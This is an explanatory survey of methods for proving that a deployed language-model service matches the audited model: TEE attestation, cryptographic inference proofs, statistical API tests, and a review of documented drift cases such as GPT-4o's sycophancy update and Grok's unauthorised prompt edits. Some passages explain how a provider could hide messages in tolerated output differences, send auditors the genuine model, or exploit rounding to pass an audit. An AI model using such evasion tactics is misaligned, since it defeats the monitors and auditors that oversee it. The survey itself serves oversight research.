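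A dishonest provider could use the tolerance to send hidden messages. With 98% agreement, an answer of 400 tokens has about eight places where two honest runs may differ. If the provider can choose between two tokens at each place, it can hide roughly eight bits in every answer, or a megabyte in a million answers. Cankaya worries about this in agreements between rival countries, where an inspector might monitor all traffic leaving a data centre. Statistical checks can limit how much data a provider hides this way, but they cannot prevent it entirely.

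All these checks need someone with access to the weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, put the check inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the provider's site, so the weights stay with the provider. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and gives the client digests of the values that pass between blocks of layers. The client later picks a few blocks at random, and the TEE recomputes only those, again within a tolerance, so it never has to hold the whole model. If a provider cheated in one block out of twenty and the client checked two, the client would detect it one time in ten, so the method depends on repeated audits.

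### Reports from trusted hardware

Where the hardware has room for the whole model, the model can run inside the TEE from the start. An attested act then takes five steps:

1. The hardware loads the program that will run the model and hashes it. Engineers call this digest the measurement.
2. The program loads the weights and hashes them.
3. The program receives the input, runs the model, and hashes the input and the output.
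4. The program combines its digests into one and hands it to the hardware, which signs a report with the measurement and the combined digest.
5. A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement and the digests with the expected values.

The employee can't get the invented sentence signed, because the program signs only outputs it has computed. The employee could write another program that signs anything, but that program would have a different measurement. The reader therefore has to know what the measured program does. This is easiest if the source code is public and anyone can build the program from it and get the same measurement.

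*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype for regulators who want to observe AI agents before their release. It runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with TEEs. One model plans which tools the task requires, and a second model carries out the plan. A monitor compares each proposed action with the plan and blocks any that don't match. Every action, allowed or blocked, becomes an entry in a hash chain like the one for the pharmacy's agent. Since anyone can compute a consistent chain for a forged run, the hardware signs the last value of the chain and a digest that records how the run branched among several agents. The entries also include a digest of each participating model's weights.

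A hardware report takes about 4 milliseconds, so KNOX avoids requesting one for every record. It creates a signing key inside the TEE and includes the public key in a single hardware report. Each signature then takes about 0.1 milliseconds. KNOX itself added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from using a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues put below 7% based on earlier benchmarks. The agents tested used models of 8 to 14 billion weights, and their tools returned placeholder responses.

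A signed report covers only what the measured program puts into it. KNOX limits which operating-system functions an agent may use, but the hardware report does not directly show that the software installed these limits. The report also does not show that a judgement is correct. KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an agent may disclose personal data under European or American privacy law, and for one of the three agents this model allowed 18% of the forbidden disclosures. The record would correctly show that the model had approved each of these disclosures.

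Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from TEEs, which has weakened trust in this hardware. Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks, and Duddu and colleagues exclude them too. That is reasonable for a customer who fears other customers or a remote intruder, but less reassuring when the provider is the suspect, since the provider often owns the building and has physical access to the machines. A provider that extracted a signing key could sign a record of something that never happened, and the signature would still verify.

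FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current TEEs as typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because the models' weights take up several terabytes. It suggests enclosures that prevent physical tampering or at least record it. It also reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would provably attribute a model's outputs to specific weights.

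### Proofs of the calculation

A cryptographic proof requires no trust in a chip or an auditor. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, states the claim to prove as

y = F(W, x, r),

where W stands for the weights behind a published commitment, x for the prompt, r for a seed that the provider did not choose and y for the output. F is the complete procedure for running the model, including sampling and the rule for when to stop. The reader checks the proof against the commitment and never needs the weights.

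Proof systems work with whole numbers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. For operations that do not fit this form, the software publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table.

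*Sable* works with remainders after division by the prime 2,130,706,433. The numbers 5 and 2,130,706,438 leave the same remainder, so a provider could swap one for the other and still satisfy every equation. Solberg therefore proves limits on the size of every value. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 537 million, which is safely below the prime.

On one high-end GPU, *Sable* proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open models.

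The largest model with a reported proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve produced the proof while keeping the weights hidden, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with it. On one GPU, FlashProve can handle 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time, proving about 111 tokens per second, or one text every nine seconds on average. By default, however, each proof covers only the choice of one token after the text. It does not check random sampling or reveal whether the provider cut a reply short. These limits matter for an act record, which should cover the whole answer.

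FlashProve's commitment can also support proofs for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by hiding the weights with fresh random values in every proof. However, the provider has to store about 32 extra bytes per weight, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

These figures make the usual objection to such proofs outdated. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, whereas *Sable* proves a whole sequence at once. Solberg also reports that *Sable* takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than the older system. Some published systems are still far from practical use. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a small model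 from 2019, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor, and that the length of the text affected the time much more than the precision of the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system for the very large DeepSeek-V3 but gives timings only for some of its components.

The proofs in *NanoZK* (2026) are much smaller than *Sable*'s, at less than 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, but the tests covered only small models.

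The harder problem for a reviewer is that, as with VRMaaS, the proof covers a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic. Here that version uses whole numbers, and its outputs can differ from the original's. On a standard text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts.

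Most of this does not show up in benchmark scores, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change. The whole-number versions of two other Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and *ZKTorch* (2025) found no loss of accuracy on a standard set of models. A verdict on an act concerns an individual answer, so a provider that wants to use proofs should serve the whole-number version to its users, and reviewers should test that version.

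A provider does not have to prove every output. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make most sense when an auditor asks for them. They also describe a system by Guo and colleagues that records all requests in a hash chain and proves a random sample, so the provider has fixed every answer before it learns which ones it must prove.

### Checking a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider puts all the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker then picks one value in the last layer. The provider reveals the weights and earlier values used to compute it, with their Merkle proofs, and the checker recomputes the value. The checker then picks one of those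 earlier values and repeats the process until the path reaches the input.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to produce its proof. Anchuri and colleagues report that the checker receives about 3.4 megabytes of data, compared with 183 kilobytes for the older system, but finishes checking in 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds.

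Each path covers only a tiny part of the calculation. If a provider's cheating affected 1% of the paths, a checker who followed 100 of them would notice it 63% of the time. The method therefore relies on the statistical claim that a different model produces different values nearly everywhere. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways to fake a run, such as searching for intermediate values that lead to a chosen output. They detected every attempt, but someone may find a better attack. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which matters if the provider wants to keep them secret.

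Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for repeated audits and for providers who would lose money if an auditor caught them. For a dispute about a single answer, they describe another procedure, in which two competing servers run the same model. If the outputs differ, the checker compares the servers' commitments at the halfway point of the calculation, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on. For a calculation of a million steps, about 20 comparisons narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the checker can recompute. The procedure identifies the correct output as long as one of the servers is honest, but both servers need the weights and must round numbers identically.

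## How a deployed model comes to differ from the audited one

Drift means any difference between the system a reviewer audited and the system users reach, whatever its cause. Companies have documented several cases, often after users complained. The table sorts these cases by the component that changed and lists, for each one, the field that would have differed in the pharmacy chatbot's act record.

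| What changed | Documented case | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026; Llama 4 on a leaderboard, April 2025 | `model_manifest` |
| Update under an unchanged name | GPT-4o, April 2025 | `model_manifest` |
| Instructions | Grok, May 2025 | `system_prompt` |
| Serving software | Claude, August and September 2025 | `inference_code` |
| Routing | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | `model_manifest`, for each answer |
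| Surrounding software | GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark, September 2026 | `history` and `input_text` |

### New weights under the same name

Outside evaluators sometimes test a model while its developer is still working on it. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The model could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment.

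AISI then received a newer checkpoint, meaning weights saved at a different point in training. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The May weights had the same name as the earlier ones, so anyone who relied on the April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have been wrong about them.

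Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to measure the improvement well. If the nine successes on "The Last Ones" were randomly distributed among the twenty attempts, a gap at least this wide would occur about 37% of the time. The successes on "Cooling Tower" are further evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Comparing the two checkpoints' manifest digests would have immediately shown that the weights differed, but not which checkpoint was more capable.

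On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the model with a score of 1417 on the public leaderboard LMArena (Chatbot Arena), but attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted.

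LMArena then added the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that ranks that version 32nd. If LMArena had published a manifest digest beside the score of 1417, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have hashed the files and seen that they did not match it.

Users of a closed model can't check its weights against a hash, and they can learn little from its name about which version they are using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

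OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Results from the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. Because it expected a subtle effect, it did not proactively announce the update.

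The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Act records from that week would have shown a new `model_manifest` from Thursday, a new `system_prompt` from Sunday night and the old manifest again by Tuesday. Users would have known from the digests that the model had changed, and when, but not whether it was sycophantic.

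### New instructions

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, including one where a user had asked about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This edit would have changed the `system_prompt` digest, but a verdict tied only to the weights would still have matched.

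xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, in the words that IT-Online reproduces, the public could review "every prompt change". Two months later Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI traced them to an update in the code that prepares the bot's input, which it called "independent of the underlying language model", according to NDTV's *We Deeply Apologise*. The update stayed active for 16 hours and introduced instructions such as not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this sentence does not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published.

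A published prompt is no evidence that the service uses it. A `system_prompt` field can have the same weakness, because it still matches if the software hashes the official prompt and then adds more instructions. The digest of the full input text would reveal the addition.

### Serving faults

Some differences are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025 and distinguishes two symptoms that later accounts tend to treat as one.

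The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers Anthropic had configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

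This kind of fault is hard to find by sampling. If an outsider had sent 100 independent requests when the rate was 0.8%, there would have been a 45% chance that none was affected. In practice, requests from one account were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The other two faults came with software that Anthropic deployed on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters. A rewrite of the sampling code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The compiled code sometimes dropped the most probable token, depending on the batch size and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched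 on.

All three would have shown up in `inference_code` if its digest covers the server's settings and the compiled program as well as the source code. But providers update their software constantly, so users would see many new digests and could not tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The compiler bug had also existed since at least December 2024, hidden by a workaround, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object to the old software's digest.

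An exact replay can also miss the fault, since rerunning a faulty program under the same conditions reproduces the fault. A rerun on other hardware is more likely to reveal it. Anthropic's example of the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

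### Several models behind one name

A product sold under a single name can be designed to send requests to more than one model. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, alongside Claude Fable 5. When one of them flags a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In June 2026, the fallback was still Opus 4.8. This switching is on by default, but if a user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

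Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 across the company's apps. Developers who use the application programming interface (API) have to opt in. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows that without this opt-in, a blocked API request comes back marked as a refusal.

One conversation can therefore contain answers from two sets of weights, so each answer needs its own `model_manifest` digest. The record should also identify the classifier, but the pharmacy's example has no field for it. If Anthropic made a classifier less sensitive, Fable 5 would answer more of the dangerous requests it receives, even though neither model had changed.

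Until June 2026, one of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible to users. It applied to requests about developing advanced language models, including suspected attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong trade-off" and made the safeguard's fallback visible. Before that change, a researcher testing Fable 5 could not tell whether the safeguard had shaped an answer.

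### Software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. A harness, the software that connects the model to the games, determines what the model receives at each step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, and the Standard run cost about $26,000.

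The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", so the difference does not come from letting the model think longer. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A verdict that Astra can't do some dangerous task could therefore become false as soon as a customer connects Astra to better software. The `history` and `input_text` digests would differ between the two harnesses at each step, and an agent's record should also include a digest of the harness.

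A product's users can experience the same kind of drift without any change to the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the software around its models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful until a fix on 10 April.
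- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a reviewer who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code got worse answers. In an act record, the changes would have appeared under the sampling settings (if these include reasoning effort), `history` and `system_prompt`.

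### Testing a service from its answers

Few services give their users any digest, so researchers have looked for ways to recognise a model from its answers alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) set out the approach that most later work builds on. It treats the problem as a two-sample test: given one set of answers from the reference model and one from the API, could both have come from the same distribution? For an open model, the auditor proceeds as follows:

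1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Run the published weights on these prompts several times and save the answers.
3. Send the same prompts to the API and save its answers.
4. Choose a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. With the Hamming kernel, the score depends on how many positions hold different characters or tokens.
5. Compute the distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
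6. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times.
7. Conclude that the API differs if the original distance is larger than 95% of the distances from random splits.

Write x and x′ for two answers from the reference model to a prompt, and y and y′ for two from the API. Then

MMD = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y).

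If the API serves the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Choose red or blue", and k is 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise. The reference model outputs "red" 70 times in 100, and the API does so 50 times in 100. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two API answers match with probability 0.50, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. Fewer than 1% of random splits would give a distance that large, so the auditor concludes that the API differs. If each side gave only ten answers, with seven "red" from the reference model and five from the API, about 65% of random splits would give a distance at least as large, and the auditor could not tell whether the API differs.

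Long answers almost never match exactly, so an exact-match kernel would score nearly every pair zero. The Hamming kernel gives partial credit, so a small sample contains more usable information.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports the best-known result of the 2024 work, which found that a third of the Llama endpoints it audited deviated from the reference weights. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The 2026 paper still treats this result as the main evidence that the problem is common, although the figure is old for a fast-moving market. It counts every endpoint whose answers differed enough from the reference, whatever the reason, so it does not show that a third of providers cheated.

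### More sensitive tests

Later studies found the original test weak at detecting small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured its statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For quantised copies of smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. The test is designed to have a 5% false alarm rate, so at a power of 0.05 it flags a quantised copy no more often than an identical one. The study also found large distances between genuine copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider, because their software differed.

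*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer per prompt from the API and compares it with many from the reference model, typically 100, as Karvonen and colleagues explain. The auditor scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, then finds where the API's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts the positions should be evenly spread. A cluster at one end suggests that the API is serving a different model.

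In the paper's experiments, this rank test beat the MMD test and a simpler baseline in all six settings where a hidden system prompt told the model to break its rules. Quantisation was harder to detect. The experiments included 4-bit and 8-bit copies of three models, and all three tests had almost no power on the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test did best in three of the other four cases.

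Token-DiFR has an advantage over these tests because its auditor knows the seed. Without the seed, many different answers are consistent with the same model.

*One Token Is Enough* describes a method that needs even less from the API. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and when asked to pick a number or flip a coin, they give some answers more often than others. These biases differ between models, so an auditor can request a single token many times and compare the proportions of each answer. Because the method compares many models, it can also suggest which family a substitute belongs to.

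*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studies gateways, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. A gateway might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Let ε be the share it diverts, q the probability that a diverted request gives the substitute away, and δ the acceptable chance of missing it. The number of queries needed is about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

If each diverted request has a 40% chance of being detected (q = 0.4) and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution entirely (δ = 0.05), the audit needs about 8 queries when the gateway diverts every request and 150 when it diverts one in twenty. The paper puts the false-alarm rate at about 5% at least, so when substitution is rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections. On suitable prompts the method could detect 4-bit copies, and detection improved with model size. It could not distinguish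 neighbouring temperature settings, so it avoids accusing honest providers over small differences in temperature but misses a real difference in how the outputs were generated.

*API-TAIL* (2026) argues that small values of ε matter most in practice, since they save the provider money while leaving most answers unchanged. It also explains why honest providers fail tests that compare an API with one reference set-up. Providers choose their own temperature, token cut-offs, repetition penalties, default system prompt and software, and usually don't document any of them, so an auditor will mistake some of these choices for a different model.

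### What the tests miss

Statistical tests are unlikely to include some of the inputs a reviewer cares about. Suppose a provider edits the chat template so that the model recommends a certain company whenever a user mentions one of its competitors. Unless the auditor's prompts mention that competitor, the answers will follow the expected distribution. Likewise, a change to a biology classifier, or to any other component that acts only on rare topics, won't show up unless the prompts cover those topics.

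A provider can also send the auditor's requests to the genuine model while serving other users a different one, if it recognises the auditor's account or notices the same prompt arriving many times. The auditor can make this harder by sending each prompt only once and using several ordinary accounts.

For closed models, nobody outside the company has the reference weights, but an auditor can save answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them. *Model Equality Testing* requires only samples from both sides, so the calculation is the same with saved answers. However, it can show only that the service has changed since the audit, not that the audited service ran the weights named in the provider's record. None of these tests can identify which component changed, which a reviewer would want to know when deciding whether an old verdict still applies.

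### Error, cost-cutting and deception

Digests mainly help the provider when the change is an honest mistake. Its deployment software can check the digests of the weights, prompt and code against an approved list and block the deployment if any digest is not on the list. This could have blocked the edit to Grok's prompt in May, unless the person who made the edit could also change the list. It would not have stopped the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. The change that introduced the bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, so Anthropic would have added the new code's digest to the list.

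Suppose a provider can save a million dollars a year by secretly serving a quantised copy of a model, and audits have a 20% chance of noticing within the year. For a provider that considers only money, cheating is profitable if the penalty is below five million dollars. A signed digest can raise the penalty, because "we served these exact files" is a more definite falsehood than "we served Llama". Auditors can also use the digest to identify the exact reference weights, which can improve their chance of detecting the swap. The provider can still offer the cheaper copy honestly by publishing that copy's digest.

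Companies sometimes deliberately make undisclosed changes for reasons other than saving money or defrauding anyone, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. A company may have good reasons to hide a safeguard's details from people who would evade it. It could still publish a commitment to the safeguard's code, so that users know the safeguard exists and can see when it changes, and let an auditor inspect the code.

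A provider that intends to deceive can publish the approved digest and serve a different model. This may be worse than publishing no digest, because users who would have doubted a product name alone may trust a 64-character value that matches a favourable verdict. The digest does give investigators a precise claim to check if they gain access to the servers or an employee comes forward. Until then, it deters this provider only if some protocol ties it to the answers users receive.

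## Tying an audit result to the deployed service

A protocol can tie an audit to the deployed service by showing the same hardware-checked digest in the audit result, when the service starts and with every answer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and tested such a protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They assume that the provider won't hand over its weights, that the auditor will show the tests only to a regulator, and that neither trusts the cloud company whose machines they use.

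### From the audit to the answer

Each stage of the protocol runs in its own trusted execution environment (TEE) and opens with the same exchange. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and issues a signed report containing the image's measurement and the public key. Anyone with a secret to send compares the measurement with the published image, then encrypts the secret so that only the program inside that TEE can read it. The stages are:

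1. Preparation. The provider sends its full model, M. The TEE quantises it into a smaller model, Mq, hashes both, and publishes a signed statement that Mq came from M. Providers can skip this stage if M is small enough to audit directly.
2. Audit. The provider sends Mq, and the auditor sends the test code and data. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps them from interfering with the rest of the program. It then publishes a single result, R, in a transparency log, with the digests of the model and the tests.
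3. Service. A new TEE fetches the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own report. The provider loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match the log. The user checks the report and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement that covers the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and R.

If the pharmacy's chatbot ran this way, the customer could show a regulator a bad answer together with the audit that the model had passed.

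An implementation would have to fill some gaps. In the published pseudocode for the audit stage, the TEE signs the digests of the model and the tests but not R, although the text says it signs R too. Unless R is signed, someone could put a better score next to a valid signature. The statement that comes with each answer has no separate field for a system prompt or sampling settings. Users can check these if they are part of the measured software image, but if the provider supplies them later, it can change them without changing the model's digest.

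A provider might also try to suppress a bad result. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block messages, so someone who controls the network could block an unfavourable R before it reaches the log. The auditor would notice, because the audit can't start without the auditor's files. For outsiders to notice too, the auditor would have to log the start of every audit.

Because the test code returns only one number, it can leak little of the weights, but nobody can later review the individual acts behind that number. The TEE could also publish the 32-byte Merkle root of the act records and send the encrypted records to the auditor, who could then open the record of any disputed act.

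### A slow prototype

The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which run on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, with 4-bit weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests without an enclave and with a 16-bit version of the model on a GPU.

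| | 4-bit model in an enclave | 4-bit model, same number of cores, no enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to the reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Part of the difference comes from renting a larger machine, since the enclave cannot use all of its cores.

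At this speed, a 400-token answer takes more than three and a half minutes. Copying the model into the enclave takes up to two more minutes, and the protocol requires a new enclave for every user session so that nothing leaks from one conversation into the next. That rule would also prevent a provider from processing many users' requests in one batch, as commercial services do to keep costs down.

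The accuracy figures are rough. A third run of the 4-bit model, on eight cores without an enclave, scored 48.6% on MMLU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the 4-bit runs to random sampling. The 7.5-percentage-point gap between the enclave and the GPU is larger, but it doesn't measure the effect of quantisation alone, because the GPU version also used a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

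### Auditing a copy

The protocol allows a provider to audit Mq and then serve M to users. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the signed statement from the preparation stage can convince others that the audit of Mq is a valid approximation. The statement proves that a known program rounded M's weights to produce Mq, but not that M behaves like Mq.

Their own experiments provide some evidence that rounding does little harm on average. Copies rounded to 2, 4 and 8 bits gave toxic replies to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts, respectively. Counting only answers in a usable format, the 4-bit copy got 56.2% of the MMLU questions right and the 8-bit copy 57.5%. However, the 2-bit copy, which had the fewest toxic replies, produced the most unusable answers on MMLU, so a low toxicity rate may partly reflect a damaged model.

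Two models can also have similar failure totals but fail on different prompts. On ToxicChat, the 4-bit model in the enclave failed on 12 prompts and the 16-bit model failed on 13. Their results could have differed on as few as 1 prompt, if the 16-bit model failed on all of the same 12, or as many as 25, if the failures didn't overlap. A reviewer who wants to extend a verdict from Mq to M therefore needs the results for each prompt.

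A dishonest developer could exploit the rounding. If the program rounds weights to the nearest tenth, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so the developer can change M's weights within these ranges without changing Mq's behaviour or digest. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16, so each 4-bit value stands for about 4,000 16-bit values on average. The developer could search this space for a version of M that behaves badly even though Mq passes the audit.

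The simplest remedy is to serve Mq itself, which the protocol also allows. Users then get answers from exactly the weights that the auditor tested, with some loss of quality. Alternatively, the TEE could run M and Mq on the same prompts and publish how often the verdicts differ. This would put a bound on how often the two models disagree on ordinary inputs, but it would probably miss a difference that a developer had designed to appear only when a prompt contains a rare phrase.

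Schnabl and colleagues mention that the preparation stage could also cover fine-tuning. For models too large to fine-tune inside a TEE, the system by Jin and colleagues could provide evidence of where the model came from, since its spot checks cover fine-tuning too. But fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals altogether, so proof that a model came from the audited one is even weaker evidence that the audit result still holds after fine-tuning than after rounding.

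### Enclaves on GPUs

If the hardware can hold M, the auditor can test it directly. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but later figures are much lower. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports almost no slowdown for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and up to 7% for a small one. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), most of the extra time goes into moving data to and from the GPU and starting its programs, and calculation takes up a larger share of the time in a larger model.

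*Confidential LLM Inference* describes two weaknesses in NVIDIA's H100, the first widely available GPU with this protection. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and it does not protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so several H100s have to exchange data through the main processor. The next generation, Blackwell, addresses both weaknesses, but in September 2025 no cloud company offered it with the protection switched on.

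*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) lists proving that a given safety evaluation produced a given result as a possible use of TEEs, but describes TEEs as suitable mainly for tasks on a single GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections among several GPUs. A user can check signed reports from both the Intel processor and the GPUs, and the GPUs release their session keys only after these checks succeed. Auditors could therefore test many multi-GPU models inside TEEs without quantising them to fit on one GPU.

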